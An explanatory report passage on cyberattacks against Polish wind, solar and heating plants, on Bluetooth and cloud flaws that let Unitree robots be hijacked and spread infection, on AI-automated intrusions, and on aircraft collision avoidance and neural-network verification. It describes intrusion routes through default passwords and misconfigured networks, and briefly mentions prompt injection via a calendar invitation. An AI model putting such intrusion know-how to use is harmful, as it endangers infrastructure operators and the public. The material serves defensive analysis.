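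Local operation keeps the home working during an internet or cloud outage. Fixed rules can run on a small, inexpensive computer in the house, but AI assistants are harder to run locally. The video model that Zhang and colleagues used needs about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than a normal home computer has. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tried to run models on their own machine, ran out of memory and had to use a hosting service. Gemma, which a household could in principle run itself, reached 69% of Astra's score in HomeLoop. A local system also needs someone to install updates and replace failed parts. It is sensible to run heating limits, locks and alarms locally and use the cloud only for requests that can wait.

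Physical cut-offs work even if all the software fails. A thermal switch can disconnect a heater at a fixed temperature, and a metal stop can prevent a window from opening more than a few centimetres. In the January example, the stop would have kept the burglar out despite the rule from July. But the stop also reduces ventilation in summer and can block an escape route in a fire, so residents need to be able to release it by hand. A thermal switch protects against fire but not discomfort, because its limit must be high enough for the heater to work normally. Someone also has to fit and test these parts. A motorised lock needs a key or handle that still works without power.

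## Attacks on solar farms and robots that share one weakness

A weakness that many sites share can expose all of them on the same day, whereas a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation (prompt injection) can give an attacker control of one home. On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, intruders sabotaged more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and attacked two plants that produce heat and electricity. They demanded no ransom, and CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, compared the attacks to arson in its January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

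The intruders damaged equipment that followed fixed rules, not a learned model, and they made only minor use of AI themselves. A language model probably wrote much of the script that destroyed files at a manufacturing company the same day. The script overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but it ran more slowly than one that overwrites whole files.

### What the Polish sites had in common

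A wind or solar farm feeds electricity into the grid through a substation, where usually nobody works. The company that runs the local grid monitors and controls the substation remotely, and maintenance firms also log in remotely.

Every affected site used the same brand of firewall to protect its network and give staff remote access. The firewall's login page was open to the internet and required no second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Companies in this industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many of them. CERT Polska could not establish whether this happened, because the intruders reset the firewalls and erased the records on them.

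Many devices behind the firewalls still had default passwords. The sites had often divided their networks into segments, but the firewall controlled traffic between them, so an intruder who controlled the firewall could reach every segment.

Most substation computers in the affected group had the same kind of preset password, which the intruders already knew. Where a computer had a different password, the intruders tried to guess it, failed and left the computer undamaged. The comparison is small, but it is direct evidence that unique passwords limit the damage even after an intruder has entered the network.

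### The damage, and why the power stayed on

| Equipment | Purpose | What the intruders did |
|---|---|---|
| Remote terminal units | Let the grid company monitor and control the substation | Installed corrupted software or deleted files |
| Protection relays, in two cases | Detect electrical faults and isolate them | Deleted essential files |
| Serial device servers | Connect older equipment to the network | Reset them and locked out the owners |
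| Substation computers | Display the state of the equipment | Ran a program that destroys files |
| Firewalls | Control access to the site | Reset them to factory settings |

Damage to the remote terminal units cut the farms' connection to the grid companies, which could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely. The farms kept producing electricity because these units handled communication, not generation. The robotaxis in Wuhan probably also lost their connection, but they stopped where they were.

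The intruders had enough access to disrupt generation as well. CERT Polska reported that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of Poland's supply. Spain's grid collapsed after losing about 2 gigawatts, but its voltage was already high.

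Polish authorities said earlier that a successful attack could have cut off power to 500,000 people, according to Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper*. Both statements can be true, because a large local outage does not necessarily bring down the national grid.

The larger of the two heating plants supplies nearly half a million customers. The intruders used a central server to send the file-destroying program to the plant's computers. Security software on those computers raised an alarm when the program began to change decoy files. The software stopped the program on more than 100 machines, and a second attempt that day also failed. CERT Polska found suspicious activity in the plant's network from as early as March 2025 but could not confirm that the same people were responsible.

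*Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by the industrial security company Dragos, calls the attack in Poland the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources at scale. Dragos had previously dealt with attacks on single sites. When many small solar farms have the same weakness, their combined capacity matters to an attacker, even if each farm may not seem worth much protection.

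### From a wind farm to a second heating plant

CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had entered the smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes the route.

The intruders got into the heating plant through a wind farm. The farm had a mobile router that communicated with the grid company over a private mobile network, separate from the public internet. The plant had a controller on the same network. A configuration error allowed any device on the network to contact any other, and the controller still had its default password. From the controller, the intruders could reach the machines that ran the plant.

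To prevent intrusions of this kind, the grid company required commands to a substation to travel over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to enter the grid company's own systems. The wind farm followed this rule, but the rule did not cover the router's management page, which the intruders could reach through the farm's firewall. The installers had replaced the router's default password, and CERT Polska could not determine how the intruders got past the new one.

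The intruders began searching the private network on 18 December, eleven days before the attack. They tried several times to log in to the heating plant's own firewall and failed, but they were already inside the network. At about 7 am on 29 December, they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down.

Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the staff first assumed a contractor had made a mistake. The staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the intruders were still connected. They reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the control programs, which kept the outage short. Customers continued to receive heat and electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' records, which made the investigation harder.

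The plant reported the shutdown only for information, but CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other incidents that day. Without the report, the link to the wind farm might have gone unnoticed.

### Disputed attribution

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the intruders used largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Dragonfly. In an August 2025 alert, the FBI attributed similar intrusions into network equipment to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB).

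The security company ESET (2026) instead attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, another group aligned with Russia, because the file-destroying program resembled Sandworm's earlier ones. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a group that overlaps with Sandworm. Dragos also holds that group responsible for attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016.

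CERT Polska considered the similarities between the programs too general to identify the attacker, but it did not rule out that Sandworm took part. The two conclusions are based on different evidence, and groups can share tools or work together. According to European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks*, the Polish secret services had not identified a suspect.

### Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots

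The Polish intruders had to enter each site. A compromised robot might be able to attack the next robot itself.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two humanoid and two four-legged robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi through Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The robots gave access to anyone who used the encryption keys built into their software, and those keys had been public since July, so someone nearby could take complete control. According to INCIBE's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw affected several models because Unitree develops their software from the same code.

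Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could find and infect others. Their published example only restarted a robot, so it did not demonstrate such a spread. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* pointed out that any spread would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots.

Within months, a compromised robot at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, used short-range radio to infect another robot that was not connected to any network, according to OODA Loop's *Single Voice Command Exposes Humanoid Robots to Hijacking and Cascading Attacks*. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* reported that Unitree had emphasised that its robots work offline by default, but staying off the internet does not protect a robot that still accepts commands over a local radio link.

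In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed new flaws in Unitree's G1, a humanoid robot that costs about $20,000. One was in Unitree's cloud service, which would give a robot's encryption key to any registered user without checking who owned the robot. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Laflamme tested the attack's spread between two robots in the same room.

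That test is good evidence that one G1 could compromise another. Novel Bits, a Bluetooth newsletter, extrapolated that the attack could continue from robot to robot indefinitely. Each further step needs another vulnerable robot that is switched on and within range, and a test with two robots cannot show how often the attack would succeed in a warehouse with fifty.

The flaws were in ordinary software, not in the learned models that robots use to see or move. But Laflamme warned that an intruder with full control can replace those models or switch off collision detection. The G1 weighs about 40 kilograms. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a hijacked Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller and rushed towards a reporter, swinging its fist.

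### How Unitree responded

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped answering in July, and the pair made the flaw public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon. It is unclear how many robots received them. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* relays a report that independent researchers had still not documented a public update for the 2025 flaw, but this is weak evidence because it is secondhand.

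Unitree responded much better in 2026. It fixed the cloud service about two months after Laflamme's report and paid him $5,000. He described the cooperation as close to ideal. Qiao reported that the company set up a security department in the second half of 2025, which may help explain the change.

The correction protected every G1 from strangers at once because Unitree only had to change its own server. The Bluetooth flaws are in the robots, so fixing them requires new software on each machine. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that when Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, no fixed version had been confirmed and owners could still obtain the keys to their own robots. An intruder who took over a company's account might therefore still have been able to attack that company's fleet.

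### When an infection grows and when it dies out

An attacker working from outside has to reach every machine. Automated tools can make this fast, and the attacker can then act on all the machines at once, as in the simulated attacks with hijacked air conditioners. But disconnecting the machines from the internet blocks the attack. When an infection spreads from device to device, every compromised machine becomes a new source, so the attacker can start it and leave. The infection can also reach offline machines if they are close to one another.

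The attack on the smaller Polish heating plant combined the two. The intruders moved from device to device, but the days of searching and failed logins suggest that people directed much of the attack.

Suppose each compromised robot reaches four others, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. Each compromised robot then compromises two more on average (4 × 0.5). Those two compromise four, and the four compromise eight. After seven rounds, 255 robots are compromised, which takes 70 minutes if each round takes ten.

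Now suppose owners have patched 60% of the robots with an update that removes the flaw. On average, only 1.6 of the four robots within reach are still vulnerable, so each compromised robot compromises 0.8 more (4 × 0.4 × 0.5). Each round is smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out.

| Robots patched | New robots compromised by each one | Average size of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | Can keep growing while there are new robots to reach |
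| 40% | 1.2 | Can keep growing, but more slowly |
| 60% | 0.8 | 5 robots |
| 80% | 0.4 | Fewer than 2 robots |

The average size, including the first robot, is 1 ÷ (1 − *R*), where *R* is the number in the middle column. The formula works only if *R* is below 1. Disturbances in a line of cars have the same threshold.

These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If a compromised robot tries each neighbour twice and the attempts are independent, its chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.75. *R* is then 1.2 even with 60% of the robots patched, so the outbreak can grow again.

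Crowding has a stronger effect. If 30 robots share a hall and all are within range of one another, each can reach 29 others. Keeping *R* below 1 then requires patching more than 93% of them. The average patching rate across all owners can also be misleading, because if one company patches its whole fleet and another patches nothing, the second company's robots are as exposed as before.

### What changes when nobody is on site

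Unattended operation gives an intruder more time. A person who sees a robot behaving strangely may switch it off before it can attack nearby robots a second time, but nobody is there to notice in an empty warehouse at the weekend. In Poland, the intruders had access to the smaller heating plant's network for about eleven days before they did any damage. Even the staff who saw the turbine stop did not at first suspect an attack.

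Repairs also take longer when no staff are on site. The heating plant's staff were in the building and started work within about half an hour. The substations had no staff, and the intruders had disabled the equipment needed to repair them remotely.

Remote updates can quickly repair a whole fleet without sending anyone, as in Waymo's recalls. But an intruder who controls the update system can damage every machine just as quickly. In Poland, the intruders disabled many remote terminal units through the units' own update function. Makris warned that an intruder could secretly prevent a Unitree robot from installing new software. A fleet's records might then list the robot as waiting for an update that it will never install.

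### Unique passwords and separate networks

Suppose each of 30 sites has a 1% chance per year of leaking its password. The chance that at least one leaks is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). An intruder gains all 30 sites if they share a password, but usually only one if each site has its own. Separate passwords therefore reduce the average loss from almost eight sites a year to 0.3.

Unique passwords do not help if an intruder finds a list of them all or a flaw that makes the password unnecessary. Similarly, a secret encryption key offers little protection if a server gives it to strangers, as with the G1. In Poland, requiring a second proof of identity at the firewall would have made a stolen password less useful.

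Equipment suppliers have to help change default passwords, because an owner may not know that a device in a substation has one. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA advises operators to change such passwords immediately and to require suppliers and installers to enforce password changes in future.

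Separating networks limits how far an intruder can go after getting past a password. CERT Polska recommends blocking connections between devices on a private mobile network unless the devices need them. Plant operators who cannot check how such a network is configured should trust it no more than the internet. These measures are useful well beyond the affected sites, because CERT Polska found that the same configuration error is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

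The security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches suggested that owners of Unitree's robots use isolated Wi-Fi networks and disable Bluetooth. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that the G1 sends some internal messages unencrypted, so isolation also makes eavesdropping harder. Disabling Bluetooth would completely stop the spread in the example, but it also removes the usual way to set up a robot. Mayoral-Vilches said that owners have to hack the robot to secure it properly.

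### Signed updates and manual fallback

With signed updates, the maker digitally signs its software with a secret key, and each device checks the signature before installing anything and rejects altered software. Some of the Polish remote terminal units supported signed updates, but none had the feature switched on. Switching it on might not have been enough, because a flaw let intruders bypass the check until the maker fixed it in a later version.

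A signature proves where an update came from but not that it works, so a defective update from the maker passes the check on every device. A malicious update also passes if an intruder steals the maker's key. Releasing an update in stages helps with such problems, but would take too long during an outbreak that doubles every ten minutes. Owners would first have to separate the robots or switch them off.

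Switching to manual control worked at the smaller heating plant because its staff knew the process and had backups that the intruders had not destroyed. An unstaffed site needs equipment that can keep running safely by itself until a crew arrives.

A hijacked robot may not respond to its normal controller, so it needs a way to cut power to its motors that does not depend on its software. Someone has to be close enough to use this cutoff, but cutting the power can make a humanoid fall, so people need to stand clear of it.

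### The FBI's warning of December 2026

AI shortens the time defenders have to respond. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that attackers were using AI tools against government and other critical infrastructure organisations around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the tools automate an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data. The campaigns had been running since at least October.

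The FBI named no victims. Earlier that week, CISA had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving such tools, including some on infrastructure organisations, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

An FBI advisory in November had reported that some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. It listed energy and manufacturing among the targeted sectors, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). Neither warning describes physical damage, and privileged access to a computer network does not necessarily give an attacker control over a turbine. But automated tools can easily find default passwords and open login pages, and an attacker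 who needs hours instead of days can try many more sites.

The FBI therefore wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected systems, and have staff review the response afterwards. Automatically isolating physical devices is safe only if they can manage without a network connection. The Polish farms kept generating electricity after they lost theirs. If robotaxis stop in their lanes whenever they lose contact, automatic isolation could block the streets, and an intruder could deliberately cause this by triggering a false alarm.

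## Aircraft collision avoidance as tightly specified automatic coordination

When two airliners come too close, devices on board exchange radio messages and select compatible escape manoeuvres within seconds, without a central server. The system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), works independently of air traffic control, so an outage on the ground cannot disable it. It follows fixed rules and does not learn. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe. Four companies sell the equipment, and all of them use the same logic to choose and coordinate manoeuvres.

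In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the rate of mid-air collisions involving passenger and cargo jets at about one in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Better radar and procedures contributed to this decline, along with TCAS. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advice.

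### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

TCAS works in four steps:

1. It sends a radio query every one to five seconds. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their identity and altitude, and the time a reply takes gives the distance.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach.
3. Between 20 and 48 seconds before that moment, it announces "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. Between 15 and 35 seconds before, it advises a manoeuvre, such as a climb or descent.
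4. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to select a direction sends the other a restriction, such as "do not pass above". The other must then choose the opposite direction.

TCAS bases its warnings on the time left until closest approach because distance alone is a poor measure of danger. Two jets flying head-on at 900 kilometres an hour each are 17.5 kilometres apart 35 seconds before they meet. If one is overtaking the other and flying 100 kilometres an hour faster, they are less than a kilometre apart 35 seconds before they meet. TCAS therefore also gives advice when aircraft are within a set distance of each other, however slowly the gap is closing.

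TCAS calculates how far apart a standard climb and a standard descent would put the aircraft, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough. With 30 seconds' warning, an aircraft in level flight that descends at 1,500 feet a minute will be nearly 600 feet (180 metres) lower by the time of closest approach.

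Two aircraft sometimes choose to climb at the same moment. TCAS then compares the 24-bit addresses of their transponders, and the aircraft with the higher address reverses while the other keeps its choice. If both reversed, they would both descend and still be on course to collide. Random delays separate car chargers in a similar way, by giving each charger a different number.

The devices exchange these messages without anyone's approval, but pilots normally fly the manoeuvre. They disconnect the autopilot and respond within five seconds, except on Airbus aircraft whose autopilot can follow the advice. Current rules require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over TCAS. Once a pilot reports the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change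 the aircraft's path.

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had TCAS, but the business jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. This prevented the Boeing's TCAS from detecting the jet and put the jet's own TCAS on standby.

### The Überlingen collision

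On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots approached each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Both aircraft had TCAS, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for them. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds before the collision.

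| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; crew follows about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
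| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from their left.

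The controller's plan and the TCAS plan could each have worked alone, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had stayed level or climbed, the Boeing would have passed at least that far below it.

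The collision is strong evidence against the assumption that a human override always adds safety. Stopping a single faulty machine may remove a danger without creating another. But when two machines coordinate, each one's manoeuvre depends on what the other is supposed to do, so overriding one makes the other's manoeuvre unsafe. The controller also had less information than the devices. He did not know that TCAS had advised either crew, and the Boeing's crew reported its descent only 13 seconds before the collision.

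But people can also prevent a collision, as they did in an earlier case. In January 2001, a Boeing 747 over Japan followed a controller's instruction to descend while its TCAS advised a climb, and a DC-10 correctly followed its own TCAS advice to descend. Both crews saw the danger late and swerved. The manoeuvres injured 100 people, but all 677 on board the two aircraft survived.

BFU found causes beyond the actions of the Tupolev's crew. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and his employer, Skyguide, had for years tolerated having a single controller on duty at night while a colleague rested. The international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

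### Changes to the software

Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7.0, which could reverse its advice if the situation changed. But it failed to do so when two aircraft climbed or descended together and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. EUROCONTROL counts eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen.

When version 7.1 detects that one aircraft is not following its advice, it reverses the advice for the complying aircraft and changes the other's advice to match what that aircraft is already doing. It does this only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advice and at least four remain before closest approach. At Überlingen, the collision came 36 seconds after the first advice, which would have left 22 seconds in which a reversal was possible. Version 7.1 would therefore plausibly have helped, although the Boeing's crew would still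 have had to respond quickly.

The new version also replaced the spoken advice "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which didn't specify a direction, with "level off, level off". A study of French airspace had found 15 cases in two years in which pilots first did the opposite of what TCAS intended.

The standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, and Europe required it on all large civil aircraft from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. Waymo, by contrast, updated 3,871 robotaxis in two weeks. Aviation's slower process left a known weakness in service for years, but after extensive analysis, every manufacturer made the same correction.

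### Advice calculated in advance

TCAS's rules are hard to improve because changing one can affect collision risk or the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts near busy airports. Since 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a successor, ACAS X, which replaces most of the hand-written rules with a large table of numbers.

Engineers first build a probabilistic model of possible encounters. It describes each situation by the difference in altitude, each aircraft's climb or descent rate, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The model gives the probabilities of what happens next, including how late the pilot reacts. Engineers also set a very large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for giving, strengthening or reversing advice.

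Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 points for a collision and 100 for an alert. If the risk of collision without an alert is 1 in 100,000, the average penalty for staying silent is 10 points, so an alert is not worthwhile. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the average penalty for staying silent is 1,000 points. An alert that lowers that risk to 1 in 100,000 has an average penalty of 110 points, 100 for the alert plus 10 for the remaining risk, so the table selects the alert.

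The calculation works backwards from the moment of possible collision, so the penalty for not alerting now takes into account that an alert is still possible a second later. Waiting can therefore be better, for example when two aircraft are level at almost the same altitude and a few more seconds may reveal which will end up higher.

In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation in its table and selects the action with the best value. Because its sensors are imprecise, it averages the values over several possible situations, weighted by their probability. If the other aircraft has a 70% chance of being above and a 30% chance of being below, it weights the two table entries 70 to 30. The table does not change in flight, so ACAS X does not learn from experience. It uses the same tie-break as TCAS, which lets old and new devices work together.

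Katz, Moss and colleagues report that before approval, developers spent 15 months tuning the collision avoidance logic in simulation. The developers also flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and tested it for nine months in ordinary operation.

International standards have included ACAS Xa since 3 November 2022, through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. A regulation of the European Union (2025), which took effect in March 2025, allows large aircraft to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1. FlightGlobal called it the first major change to Europe's collision-avoidance rules since 2015. A month after it took effect, EUROCONTROL still could not say when the first aircraft equipped with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe.

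A version for helicopters was still in development in 2025. In January of that year, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. TCAS performed as intended, but it gives no manoeuvre advice below about 1,000 feet.

### Drones that turn as well as climb

ACAS Xu is the version for larger uncrewed aircraft. Many of these aircraft climb too slowly to avoid a collision by climbing, so ACAS Xu can also advise turns, which makes coordination harder. Two aircraft move apart if one climbs and the other descends, but the right combination of turns depends on the encounter. Aircraft flying head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu therefore uses a second optimised table to decide which restriction to send to the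 other aircraft.

The standard for ACAS Xu appeared in December 2020, but Europe had not approved the system by April 2025. The European requirement to carry collision avoidance equipment does not apply to uncrewed aircraft.

### Proofs about neural networks

An early ACAS Xu table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. The networks might give wrong advice between the points where they had been checked against the table. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing can't cover every possible input.

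*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for proving that a neural network has a given property, and tests it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each of these networks has 300 ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Once it is known which nodes are passing numbers on, the rest of the network's calculation is linear arithmetic.

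A tiny network shows how such a proof works. For an input *x*, node A computes max(0, *x*), node B computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is A − B. We can prove that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1 by checking two cases. If *x* is zero or positive, B is zero and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, A is zero and the output is again *x*, which is below 0. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

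With 300 nodes there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive nodes, too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the required property. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the range. Reluplex considers a node's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. Often, it had to do this for about a tenth of the nodes.

The researchers checked ten properties. "Clear of conflict" is the advice that no turn is necessary.

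| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in similar situations | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
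| Advice is consistent in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 for each | Proved |
| The network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Out of time |
| With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

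The last violation was a real error, in which the network departed from the table it was meant to imitate. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. They judged the 35 other violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. That judgment may be reasonable, but it also shows that a proof's usefulness depends on which property is chosen for it to establish.

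None of the properties states that aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would require a model of how both aircraft move, how long they take to respond and how each piece of advice affects the next. The proofs also assume correct sensor readings. Reluplex rounded numbers in its calculations, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee a correct result.

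Extending such proofs to a robotaxi is difficult for two reasons. The worst-case computing time rises steeply with the number of nodes, and driving networks are much larger. The property is also harder to state. Each ACAS Xu network receives five numbers, including the distance and direction of the intruder, so "directly ahead" has an exact meaning. Nobody can write down every combination of camera pixels that shows a closed lane. *Conv-Reluplex*, a framework published in November 2026, extends the approach to convolutional networks, which often process images, but a faster proof would still require that definition. *Conv-Reluplex* cites the ACAS Xu networks as the evidence that the technique has potential for real systems.

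### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also limit what a learned controller can do without proving it safe. A runtime monitor checks each command before the machine carries it out. If a command could take the machine outside a safe range, control passes to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers can check completely.

Suppose a learned model drives a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second. The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, and they then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. To stop from full speed, the robot needs:

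- 0.2 metres until the next check
- 0.4 metres until the brakes respond
- 1 metre to brake

The monitor must therefore start braking while the nearest obstacle is at least 1.6 metres away. An engineer can verify this rule without understanding the learned model.

The guarantee depends on these numbers. If the floor is wet and the brakes are only half as strong, the robot needs 2.6 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. The monitor also needs a reliable measurement of the distance from a source other than the controller's learned vision model.

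The calculation also changes when the obstacle is another moving machine. If two such robots approach head-on, each needs 1.6 metres to stop, so both must start braking by the time they are 3.2 metres apart. A monitor designed for stationary obstacles would wait until they were 1.6 metres apart, which is too late to prevent a collision.

The backup also needs a safe state to put the machine in. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane creates a new danger, as in Wuhan. For ACAS Xu, a monitor could instead block any advice other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict" in the situation covered by the property that one network violated.

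### What roads and homes lack

Automatic coordination works well in the air partly because regulators and engineers have made the task narrow.

| Condition | Large aircraft | Roads | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actions | Climb or descend, and opposite choices always fit together | Braking, accelerating and steering, where the best choice depends on lanes and people nearby | Many kinds of command, with side effects through heat, light and water |
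| One shared standard | The same coordination rules for every manufacturer | Each company's own driving software | Apps and devices from many companies |
| Certified equipment | Authorities approve the device and its installation | Approval rarely covers how different companies' cars coordinate | Residents add and move devices themselves |
| Everyone takes part | Large civil aircraft must carry compatible equipment | Pedestrians, cyclists and older cars send no messages | Residents open windows and override settings |

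Small private aircraft, which operate without some of these conditions, have a mid-air collision about once every 4 million flight hours in the United States, roughly 160 times as often as jet airliners worldwide. Katz, Moss and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of collision avoidance equipment, but also to dense traffic near small airports and pilots' reliance on seeing one another. The gap therefore does not measure the effect of TCAS alone.

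Crowding is another obstacle. TCAS coordinates with one other aircraft at a time, which is usually enough because most encounters involve only two aircraft. A car in city traffic has several close neighbours, and moving away from one may mean moving towards another. Aircraft also usually have empty space above or below them.

A road standard as strict as the one for TCAS would also have drawbacks. If companies had to agree on every change, correcting a mistake in how cars recognise roadworks could take years. It would make more sense to standardise only what cars need in order to coordinate, such as a rule for which one gives way when two block each other, and let each company improve the rest of its software.

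A warehouse is closer to aviation, because one operator can choose all the robots and require them to follow the same rules. If two robots meet in a narrow corridor and both stop, they could compare serial numbers, and the one with the higher number would back out. This rule decides which robot reverses whenever two meet, but it needs an exception for when a person is standing behind that robot.

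## Who answers for the harm under European, British and Californian law

In aviation, written rules tell crews, controllers and equipment makers what each must do, so investigators of a collision know whose conduct to examine. Devices in homes and on roads involve more parties and newer rules, so when they cause harm together, it can be unclear who is to blame and who has to pay.

### The responsibility gap

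People usually blame the operator of a machine if it worked as specified, and the manufacturer if it did not. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this doesn't work for learning machines, because a person can justly be held responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual gives the operator control by describing how the machine will behave. If a machine changes its own rules during use, no manual describes its behavior any longer and its manufacturer can't predict it either, so nobody has enough control to be responsible.

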